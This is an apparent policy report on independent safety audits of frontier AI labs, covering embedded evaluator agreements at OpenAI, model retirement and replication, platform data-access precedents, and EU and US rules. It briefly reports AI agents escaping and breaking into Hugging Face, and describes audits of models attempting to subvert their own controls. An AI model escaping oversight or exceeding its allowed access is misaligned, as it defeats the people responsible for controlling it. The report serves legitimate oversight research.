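Some ways of protecting secrets would weaken the audits. The companies and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams. Staff might be less frank about a safety problem with a colleague listening, and the Forum asks for one-on-one conversations in its letter. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluation groups would need more staff if this applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between OpenAI and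 Anthropic, and readers would lose the comparison between them.

Technical methods could reduce the conflict. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators also have secrets to protect, and they explore cryptography and special hardware as solutions. For instance, a secure processor could run an evaluator's private test on a company's private model and release only the agreed result, without showing the company the questions or the evaluator the weights. Auditors could then pay for extra computing instead of relying as much on trust, though this can't protect what is said in conversations with engineers.

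### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI said on November 16 that its agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge from September. He welcomes the programme because he thinks nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it, but says it falls short of employee-level access. Safety researchers told NPR much the same.

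Apollo Research's agreement is one of the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. OpenAI wants the team to check four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
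- Strong tests and red-teaming don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results. It also promised records of changes to training, its monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged, researchers to explain all this, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. API customers can buy almost none of this.

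Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and whether readers can still assess those conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo could report this if it could confirm it from the logs or if OpenAI attested to it. Otherwise Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's faulty memory and still lets Apollo use conversations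 to decide where to look. But it also lets OpenAI block publication of anything Apollo can learn only from employees.

The other three agreements differ in what they cover and who will read the results. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

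Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but can't publish results about any such model. It can give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and take disputes there. It has promised to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Under Transluce's terms, the route to the board is close to the one requested in the letter, but OpenAI can request redactions of any "non-public information". That category is much broader than the Forum's list and covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns.

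OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, and its protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Screening helps stop someone from passing secrets to a competitor, but it also gives the company under assessment a say in who assesses it.

The first public dispute came within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. If Meinke is right, Apollo could at best examine part of the first claim. Training records for one model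 can't show whether other models attempted subversion while employees were using them.

### When the next audit depends on this one

Companies choose which evaluators to let in, and some researchers worry that this will influence the findings. An evaluator might protect its access without lying, by choosing a less awkward question, accepting a doubtful redaction, or describing a serious problem in milder language. Transluce, for example, hopes to return to OpenAI in early 2027 with broader access, but the two haven't settled the terms. A harsh report in January could make those negotiations harder. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, which gives it useful experience but also a relationship it could lose.

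METR's criticism of Anthropic and Apollo's public complaint about OpenAI suggest that evaluators can resist this pressure. Apollo complained while most of its four months remained. Evaluators with less established reputations may find it harder to object.

A merger would increase the pressure on evaluators. An evaluator that works equally with five companies loses a fifth of its access if one of them shuts it out. With two companies it loses half, and with one it loses all of it. The remaining companies could also be more selective, because a rejected evaluator would have few other places to go. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire turned the offer down. If it had accepted, OpenAI would have owned one of the four outside assessors.

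A merger would also let an evaluator embedded at both companies combine evidence from the two, because the evaluator would no longer have to keep their secrets from each other. But the evaluator would lose the comparison between two independent safety teams as those teams merged and adopted the same methods.

### When the audited company supplies the computing

OpenAI pays for the computing in Transluce's pilot, so a higher API price wouldn't add to Transluce's bill. But OpenAI might offer fewer hours in a capacity shortage, because an evaluator who wants to test an old checkpoint needs machines that OpenAI could otherwise use for customers or for training its next model. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI was really short of machines or just reluctant to share them.

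Even if investors demanded profits, the expense of computing would be a poor reason to end an audit, because providing it costs a company like Anthropic only a fraction of the list price. Its engineers' time and the risk of a leak are probably bigger concerns. But a voluntary audit brings in no revenue, so a company looking for savings could easily postpone the next one.

Evaluators spend more on staff than on anything else. Six people working for four months, at an assumed $20,000 per person per month including overheads, cost $480,000, about 300 times the token bill for the 800-run study on Claude Opus 5.5. A nonprofit that refuses payment from the company it evaluates has to raise this money elsewhere, usually from donors who could lose part of their wealth in the same crash.

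An evaluator that lost its donors might have to charge the companies it assesses, as Accenture does. Pooled funding, which Anthropic says it would prefer, would weaken the link between any one company and its assessor, but it works best with many contributors. If one of five equal contributors withdrew, the pool would lose 20% of its money. After mergers that left only two, it would lose half, so one company could threaten the whole system of audits by leaving.

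If the company under audit failed, the evaluator could lose its evidence as well as its access. Transluce's embedded staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides, so most of the raw evidence will stay with OpenAI. A buyer or a bankruptcy administrator might have little interest in preserving training logs for an unfinished safety report. Either might also lack an equivalent of the board committee that is due to receive the unredacted version of the report.

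## Replication when models are changed or withdrawn

Developers that stay in business still retire closed models every few months, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat experiments on them. For example, Apollo Research's December 2024 study of scheming tested six leading models. The table shows what has happened to them since, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, similar lists from OpenAI and Google, and a third-party guide, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026).

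| Model in the study | Status |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Retired September 24, 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Retired October 28, 2025 |
| Claude Opus 3 | Retired January 5, 2026, still available on request |
| OpenAI o1 | Shutdown scheduled for October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Shutdown scheduled for January 14, 2027 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open weights, so existing copies still work |

By mid-January 2027, a new team will probably be able to repeat the study on only two of the six models, and one of those requires Anthropic's permission. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, so a model can stay available there a little longer.

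### What has to stay the same

To rerun a study exactly, a researcher needs the same model version, settings, prompts, scaffold and test environment, as well as enough repeats to tell a real difference from chance.

Providers can remove settings that a study relied on while the model is still available. Many studies reduce random variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Google deprecated this setting in July 2026. Anthropic removed it from the API version it released in October, and its newer models reject any value but the default even on older versions of the API. Providers can also withdraw evaluation software. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation tool to close on November 30 and told users to move to Promptfoo.

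Testing whether a finding holds on a newer model is different from replicating it on the original. Suppose a 2025 paper reported that an agent broke a rule in 30% of runs, and its successor breaks it in 5%. The company may have fixed the problem, or a bug in the scaffold may have produced the original figure. Rerunning the study on the old model would help settle the question. If the company has withdrawn that model, outsiders can't check the original figure behind a claimed improvement.

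Testing newer models is more useful for finding out whether a problem still matters, and losing the original model does less harm if models from several developers show the same behaviour. Emergent misalignment is an example. OpenAI stopped letting new customers fine-tune its models in May 2026, and existing customers will lose that option on January 6, 2027. GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions will shut down on January 14. After that, outsiders won't be able to check how often the original GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers, but anyone can still repeat the experiments that Turner, Soligo and their colleagues ran on open-weight models.

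### How much warning researchers get

The three largest American developers have very different rules.

| Company | Minimum notice | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised versions, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5: announced June 11, shutdown due December 11 |
| Anthropic | 60 days for public models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: announced September 30, retired November 30 |
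| Google | No fixed period | Gemini 2.5 Pro: announced November 2, replaced December 1 |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and didn't explain why in its retirement list. A researcher who applied for OpenAI credits as soon as it announced this could wait more than four months for them, and by then both models would be gone.

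In 2025, Anthropic gave about six months' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, but it has given 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement announced since December 2025. It also gives an earliest retirement date for its current models, usually a year after release. A year is long enough for most single studies but much shorter than a doctorate.

Google sometimes closes a model to new users before withdrawing it. In September 2026, it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, saying this would preserve capacity. It said at the time that the models were not deprecated, but six weeks later it announced that it would retire 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. This kind of restriction particularly harms independent replication, because the original team can still run its experiment but a sceptic who hasn't used the model before can't.

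Notice can be much shorter than 60 days. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was withdrawing Codex, an early code-writing model. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about 100 papers had used the model. After complaints, OpenAI kept it available to researchers through its access programme, but only for a time. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues had to leave out most of one replication because the original study had used a Codex model.

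### Changes behind the same name

The model behind a name can also change. Google sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one. Since October 8, 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had then been out for eight weeks, have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From December 15, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

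Google announces these switches, but an old script keeps running without an error, so a researcher who misses the announcement could publish results under the wrong model's name. OpenAI and Anthropic reject requests for a retired model, which is less convenient for businesses but much safer for research.

Unannounced changes are harder to deal with. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways a provider could change a model already in use, such as training it further, compressing it or changing its hidden instructions. Researchers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version, such as the August 6, 2024 version of GPT-4o, instead of whichever version the name "GPT-4o" currently refers to. OpenAI says it won't make changes that affect the output of a dated version, but Angermeir and colleagues note that there is no clear evidence of how well it keeps this promise.

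Some checks for model changes are cheap. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. This helps detect when a provider swaps one model for another, but small changes within a version are harder to spot. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) proposes sending the same one-token prompt at intervals and recording the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. In tests, this method detected changes as small as one extra training step.

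The method works only with APIs that return these probabilities, and someone has to take the first measurement before the model changes. It also can't show whether a change affects a particular safety finding. Researchers would need to repeat at least some of the original runs to find that out.

### How many studies can still be rerun

Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 papers from two 2024 software-engineering conferences to find out how many published results they could reproduce. OpenAI's models appeared in 69 of them, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data. The team got only five working. It ran each experiment up to 30 times, within a budget of $500 per study, and checked whether the published figures fell inside a 95% interval calculated from the new results.

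The team partly reproduced two of the five studies and could not reproduce the other three. The largest gap was in a study that used GPT-4 to translate computer code. The original paper reported a 79.9% success rate for translations from Python, but the reruns gave 46 to 55%. The paper didn't specify the version of GPT-4, so the team had to guess. The gap could come from a different version, different software or a mistake in the original study.

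Matching results can also be weak evidence. In a study of security flaws in code, about two-thirds of the published figures fell within the expected range. But one measure of accuracy varied from 50% to 82% across the 30 reruns, so almost any plausible figure would have counted as a match.

Most of these failures were due to a lack of usable code or data, which affected 50 of the 85 papers. Withdrawn models caused problems in at least four of the 18 papers that had looked complete, so keeping every old model online would have prevented only a few of the failures. All the papers were about software engineering, so the rate for safety research could be better or worse.

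In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much research depends on AI models that are being withdrawn. They did not rerun any experiments. Instead, they used a language model to identify the AI models used in 74,029 language-processing papers, and checked a sample of 100 papers by hand. Of the 74,029 papers, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of those 20,575 papers relied on at least one version that its developer had retired or planned to retire, and 34.3% relied on at least one that had already been shut down.

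Those percentages include papers that compared several models, only one of which had been withdrawn. For 1,348 papers, about one in 15, none of the closed models from the three companies was still available. That number will probably grow quickly, because GPT-4o appears in 6,502 papers and will be withdrawn in January. Even if the right version is still available, a later researcher may not know which one to run, because only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version.

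Some studies become impossible to rerun after a few months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in its experiment became unavailable between early June and mid-August 2026.

### What a shock would do to old models

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

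Storing a model is far cheaper than running it. In the earlier hardware example, a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits needed 24 H200 chips, which would cost $69,120 a month to rent. Storing its 2 terabytes of weights would cost about $40 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. The figures for closed models are secret, but the difference is probably just as large.

A capacity shortage would encourage developers to retire models earlier, and Google's limits on Gemini 2.5 were a mild version of this. If investors demanded profits, developers would also have reason to drop models that bring in little money. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model shuts down, but few university groups could afford around $69,120 a month.

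After a crash, idle chips would make old models cheaper to run, and a healthy company could bring some back. A struggling company might lack the staff to maintain them. A merger would probably lead to more model retirements, and the new owner might shorten the notice period.

Bankruptcy could put a model's weights at risk. In the United States, a trustee liquidating a company has to raise money for its creditors, and can abandon property that is worth little or costs more to keep than it would sell for. The newest weights would attract buyers, but those of models the company had already retired might not. If nobody paid to store them, the only copies could disappear. A buyer could also keep the weights and refuse to let researchers use them.

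Deleting a dangerous model might be safer than selling it to the highest bidder, even though deletion would destroy evidence that researchers need. A government might block such a sale. There is no well-documented case of a leading developer's weights going through bankruptcy, so it is hard to predict how a court would balance these interests.

### What preserved weights, renewed access and transcripts allow

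In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it puts to significant internal use from then on. Zvi says in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this goes beyond anything he has seen from other AI companies, but that researchers still need a practical way to use past models.

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it offers little protection in a bankruptcy unless a separate contract places a copy with someone else. It gives researchers no right to use the weights, although Anthropic hopes to make past models public again at some point. Until then, preservation alone doesn't let outsiders check anything, but Anthropic, or an auditor it admits, could rerun an old experiment if a dispute arose.

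Claude Opus 3 is the exception so far. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says researchers can request API access to the retired model and that the company intends to grant it liberally. Researchers with access can repeat the original prompts, try new ones, add more runs and compare the model with its successors. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing the same for other models.

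A company could offer similar access more cheaply by running each old model for a short period. One week on 24 chips would cost about $16,000, compared with $207,000 for three months. Researchers would have to plan their replications around the schedule, but most reruns don't need a model to be available every day.

Full transcripts are useful even after a model has been withdrawn. If a team publishes every prompt, reply and tool call, along with the settings and dates, other researchers can check the counts and apply a stricter definition of misbehaviour. They can also see whether the examples in the paper were typical, or search for problems that the original team missed.

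Transcripts can't show what the model would have done with a differently worded prompt or in another hundred runs. They also don't prove which model wrote the replies. Some safety transcripts contain instructions for building weapons or breaking into computers, so a team may be able to share those transcripts only with vetted reviewers.

Dong and colleagues want authors to explain in each paper how others could check the work after the model is withdrawn. Authors could publish the raw outputs, repeat the experiment on a named open-weight model, or state that exact replication will be impossible. The open-weight option is especially useful alongside transcripts because it lets later researchers test the method itself. If they rerun the old code on the same open model and get the original result, the software and prompts still work, so any different behavior in a new closed model probably comes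 from that model.

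## Access secured by law or contract

Social media researchers lost much of their access to data in 2023 and 2024, and Europe has since tried to restore it by law. Their experience is the closest precedent for how a rise in AI prices would affect safety researchers, because both groups have relied on APIs that a company could reprice or close.

### When Twitter began to charge

Before 2023, Twitter gave academics free access to about 10 million tweets a month. Universities could also subscribe to the Decahose, a live feed of a tenth of all tweets. ABC 17 News' *Academic researchers blast Twitter’s data paywall as ‘outrageously expensive’* puts the Decahose's price at about $500 a month, while 9to5Mac (2023) reports that some users paid $200 or nothing.

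Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, for $44 billion in late 2022. In February 2023 the company told researchers that it would end free access. A former employee told Reuters reporter Dang that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs after the takeover.

| Tier in 2023 | Price per month | Tweets per month |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Middle | $5,000 | 1 million |
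| Enterprise | $42,000 to $210,000 | Up to about 200 million |

According to the researchers' comparison in Nieman Lab, the most expensive tier offered 80% fewer tweets than the Decahose at about 400 times the price. That makes each tweet about 2,000 times as expensive.

Google's doubling of its Gemini prices was far smaller than Twitter's price rise. A rise on Twitter's scale is unlikely in AI while developers are competing for business customers. But only Twitter could sell researchers a full feed of tweets, and a researcher who needs a particular closed model also depends on a single seller.

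Paying for access wouldn't have saved every study. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements using a data field that showed which application had posted a tweet. The team lost both that field and its free access while it was still collecting data. According to 9to5Mac, Twitter also told universities to delete data they had collected unless they bought an enterprise subscription. An AI company could put a similar condition in its terms, and the published transcripts that later researchers rely on could then disappear along with the model.

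### Which projects survived

In September 2023, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers about their work on X. The researchers reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform. The other 47, about 31% of the 151 projects, were continuing as studies of X, though some of those researchers expected trouble collecting new data. Researchers who had lost a project were probably more likely to reply, so the true share of continuing projects may have been higher.

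Legal risk, as well as price, deterred researchers. Dang reports that 104 of the 167 respondents worried about legal action over their data or findings. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that July after the group published critical reports.

The effect also shows up in published work. Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024), in *RIP Twitter API*, counted 33,306 studies that used Twitter data between 2006 and 2024. The annual number had grown by a median of 25% a year, then fell by 13% after Twitter began charging. That year's total was about 30% lower than it would have been if growth had continued at 25%. Growth may already have been slowing, which would make the gap smaller. But many of the 2024 studies probably used data from before the change, so the full effect would take longer to appear.

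Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) describes a May 2024 survey of 36 users, 32 of whom expected the closure to harm their work. Eleven respondents had applied for the replacement, the Meta Content Library, and four had received access. Meta told LAist that the new tool was more comprehensive, but it was open only to academic and nonprofit researchers, and news companies lost access.

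Researchers with old data, money or programming skills found it easiest to continue. Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 researchers for *Post-Post-API Age*. Some worked from archives they had built before the change, while others bought data from commercial vendors or wrote software to copy it from web pages. Copying often broke the platforms' terms and could stop working without warning. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) notes that only the richest institutions could afford X's $5,000 tier. Some researchers switched to small samples they could check by hand, and one thought this encouraged closer attention to neglected subjects.

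### The legal right to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these services' data.

Researchers apply to the platform for access to public data, such as visible posts. They can work at universities or other nonprofit organisations, inside or outside the EU, but they must study systemic risks to the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections. The platform decides who qualifies, so it still has a lot of control over who studies it.

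Mimizuka and colleagues also surveyed 180 researchers. The table shows how applications to four programmes had gone by the time they replied.

| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Refused | No decision reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

The sample was small and self-selected, and the programmes were new. TikTok had turned away two of the interviewees who worked outside universities, even though the Act covers some non-university researchers. Successful applicants also ran into problems. One looked up a politician who had posted 12 videos in a month, and TikTok's API returned 10 of them on the first attempt and 9 on the second. Another, who ran a large laboratory, said his group shared one quota, so only one project could use it at a time.

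National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators decide whether researchers can access a platform's private data, such as the results of its internal experiments. The coordinator in a researcher's own country can help with the application, but the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the final decision. Applicants must be free of commercial interests, explain why they can't get the data elsewhere, and show that they can keep it secure. Researchers studying several platforms must apply separately for each.

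No application for private data had succeeded by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller. This is partly because the process is new; the detailed rules took effect only in October 2025.

Enforcement has also been slow. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. On July 16, 2026, it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). If X meets that deadline, researchers will get the promised access nearly four years after Twitter announced the end of its free programme.

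Researchers can't count on the courts to speed up access. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that EU case law hasn't settled whether individuals can sue a large platform for breaking the Act. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. This gives companies a strong reason to comply eventually, but it doesn't cover the costs of a stalled study.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

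On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, OpenAI must comply by January 2027. Researchers will then have a legal route to data about ChatGPT, one of the most widely used AI products.

This access could help researchers study how ChatGPT affects its users, such as how often it flags conversations about self-harm or what happened when OpenAI tested a new feature. But most conversations with ChatGPT are private, so the easier route for public data will provide little. Researchers would need the route that had produced no approvals by September.

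The Act is much less useful for red-teaming or replication. It doesn't define "data", and *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer only predefined, aggregated datasets. OpenAI could argue that a model's weights, or free runs of a retired model, aren't data. The designation also doesn't cover Claude.

### What the EU's AI rules provide

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can require the developer to provide access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A university can't use this power for its own study.

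The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to a right for outside researchers. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator.

After release, signatories also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to:

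- the most capable version on the market;
- its written reasoning, where available;
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

They must publish criteria for choosing these evaluators and can't train models on the tests without permission. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and their disclosure policies can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

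A price rise would do little harm to evaluators with free access, and testing the least protected version of a model would spare them the false refusals that testers of Fable 5 encountered. But each company chooses its evaluators and decides how many are enough, so if two signatories merged, researchers would have one list to apply to instead of two.

The code also leaves room for argument about how deep the access should go. Charnock and colleagues match its three standards of "appropriate" access to their own levels. They think "best practice" means black-box access with little background information, "the state of the art" means grey-box access, and "more innovative" processes mean white-box access, but a company could reasonably defend a different reading.

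Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. Signatories are presumed to comply with the AI Act, which gives developers a reason to sign, but non-signatories can try to show compliance in another way. Legal deadlines can also change. The EU revised some of the Act's compliance dates in 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

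### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, the law behind the state's planned CalCompute cluster, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, which the law defines narrowly. Goyal and colleagues point out that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting.

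New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report to the state. Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year, but it lets them choose the auditor.

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

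In a 2023 letter, Representative Trahan's office asked Twitter to commit to not raising the price of its new API or reducing access to it. A letter from one member of Congress could not force Twitter to agree, but her current bill would give the government far more power over AI companies than she had over Twitter.

| Law or proposal | Who gets access | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Vetted researchers, the company's auditors, regulators | Researchers fund their studies; companies fund audits and a supervisory fee |
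| EU AI Act | The Commission and experts it appoints | Presumably the Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators the company selects | The company provides free access; funding for staff is not guaranteed |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside tester by right; government gets reports | The company pays for its own reporting |
| Illinois audit law | An auditor the company hires | The company |
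| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts (proposed) | Mainly government | Presumably taxpayers, unless Congress adds a fee |

Government access can be very valuable for finding dangerous capabilities, but it does little to help universities replicate research. A state evaluator may also keep its results secret or stop testing after an election. Of the AI-specific measures, only the EU code promises free access for outside evaluators, and it depends on companies agreeing to sign.

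### Fixed prices and notice periods

Contracts could protect researchers whom the law does not cover. Few university groups have the bargaining power to negotiate a contract alone, so a funder, a government or several universities together would probably have to do it.

A fixed-price contract would need to cover the discount for cached input as well as the prices of input and output tokens. If the supplier withdrew that discount, an agent study could become several times as expensive even though token prices hadn't changed. The contract should also name the exact model and set minimum rate limits, because a fixed price is useless if the supplier retires the model or allows only ten requests a day.

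A fixed price also depends on the supplier staying in business. More than two dozen British energy suppliers failed in 2021 and 2022 after wholesale prices soared. Many had sold fixed tariffs that no longer covered their costs. The regulator moved their customers to new suppliers, so their energy supply continued, but usually not at the old price. If an AI company failed, a researcher studying its closed model might find no other supplier of that model.

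Notice periods are easier for a company to accept. Meta announced in March 2024 that it would close CrowdTangle that August, which gave researchers five months to finish collecting data. But Meta didn't give them an adequate alternative, since it admitted few of them to the Content Library. A notice clause in an AI contract should stop the supplier from raising prices or tightening limits during the notice period. Otherwise, researchers rushing to finish studies could face higher bills or long queues.

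### Terms that bind a buyer

A contract can state that its promises also bind any company that buys the supplier. Competition authorities can impose a similar condition when they approve a merger, which may protect researchers better because the authority can enforce it.

In 2011, Google bought ITA Software, whose program searched flights and fares for many travel websites. The US Justice Department feared that Google would cut off rival sites, so the settlement required Google to keep licensing the software on reasonable terms for five years. In 2018, after that condition had expired, Google closed QPX Express, a low-cost version for small developers. A merger condition for AI research might likewise protect access for a few years and then lapse after researchers had come to rely on it.

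Some deals would not trigger the clause. A promise binding any buyer of Inflection, for example, would not have applied when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. A bankruptcy court may also sell a model free of the failed company's contracts. A carefully written clause could cover licensing deals and mass hiring as well as sales, but it would still be hard to enforce against a company with no staff left to run the model.

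### Buying together

Pooled purchasing gave German universities bargaining power in their dispute with the scientific publisher Elsevier, but it also disrupted their access to research. They negotiated as a group for lower prices and more free-to-read papers, and many let their old contracts lapse. Elsevier cut off their access to new articles in 2018, and the two sides did not reach a national agreement until 2023. In the meantime, researchers could ask colleagues for copies or use free versions of papers.

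Safety researchers are less able to give up access, because there is no free copy of Claude. They are also small customers. If 100 groups each ran ten 800-run studies a year on Claude Opus 5.5, they would spend about $1.6 million at list prices. Anthropic's quarterly revenue is about 10,000 times that, so losing them would hardly affect the company.

Independent researchers would have more influence if they joined a larger buyer. In August 2025, the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Governments could ask for research access as part of such deals. But the low price was a temporary offer to a customer OpenAI wanted to win.

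### Weights held by a third party

Escrow means giving something valuable to a neutral third party, which releases it when a specified event occurs. Businesses often use it for software. The supplier deposits its source code, and the customer gets a copy if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. An AI company could deposit a model's weights in the same way, to be released if the company goes bankrupt, merges or retires the model.

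An escrow agreement has to be working before the company fails. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, had written data escrow into its contracts with the companies that register them. But the system wasn't yet running when one of those companies, RegisterFly, collapsed in 2007, and customers struggled to keep control of their domains. ICANN then started requiring regular deposits. An AI escrow would need to be tested in advance, including with a trial run of the deposited model.

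Besides the weights, researchers would need the software that runs the model, its hidden instructions and any classifiers whose effects they wanted to study. Someone would also have to pay for chips, which cost far more than storage.

Under US bankruptcy law, a customer can often keep a software licence even if the bankrupt supplier abandons the contract, and this can include a right to the copy in escrow. But the customer can't force the supplier to keep running an API. Researchers would therefore be safer with a licence to model weights held in escrow than with a promise of future service.

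If the developer of a powerful closed model failed, the escrow holder could run the model for vetted researchers, much as the National Deep Inference Fabric runs open models. Releasing it to everyone immediately would be reckless. The holder would be an attractive target for thieves, so it would need security close to that of a leading AI company. A government might also block the release, as it briefly blocked foreigners' use of Fable 5.

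### A levy paid to a neutral body

A levy would make AI companies pay for independent evaluation without letting them choose or reward the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues list it among several alternatives to the usual arrangement, in which the company pays its own auditor. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular funding arrangement because there is little evidence about how well each one works.

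The best evidence comes from a 2013 study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, in which Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants. Some plants hired and paid their auditors as usual. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in the second group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limits, and the plants they audited later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment method mattered. AI audits are also harder to recheck than pollution readings.

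A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would raise $17 million, or about $68 million a year. The annual sum would pay for about 280 people at the $20,000 per person per month assumed earlier. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside evaluation of leading models.

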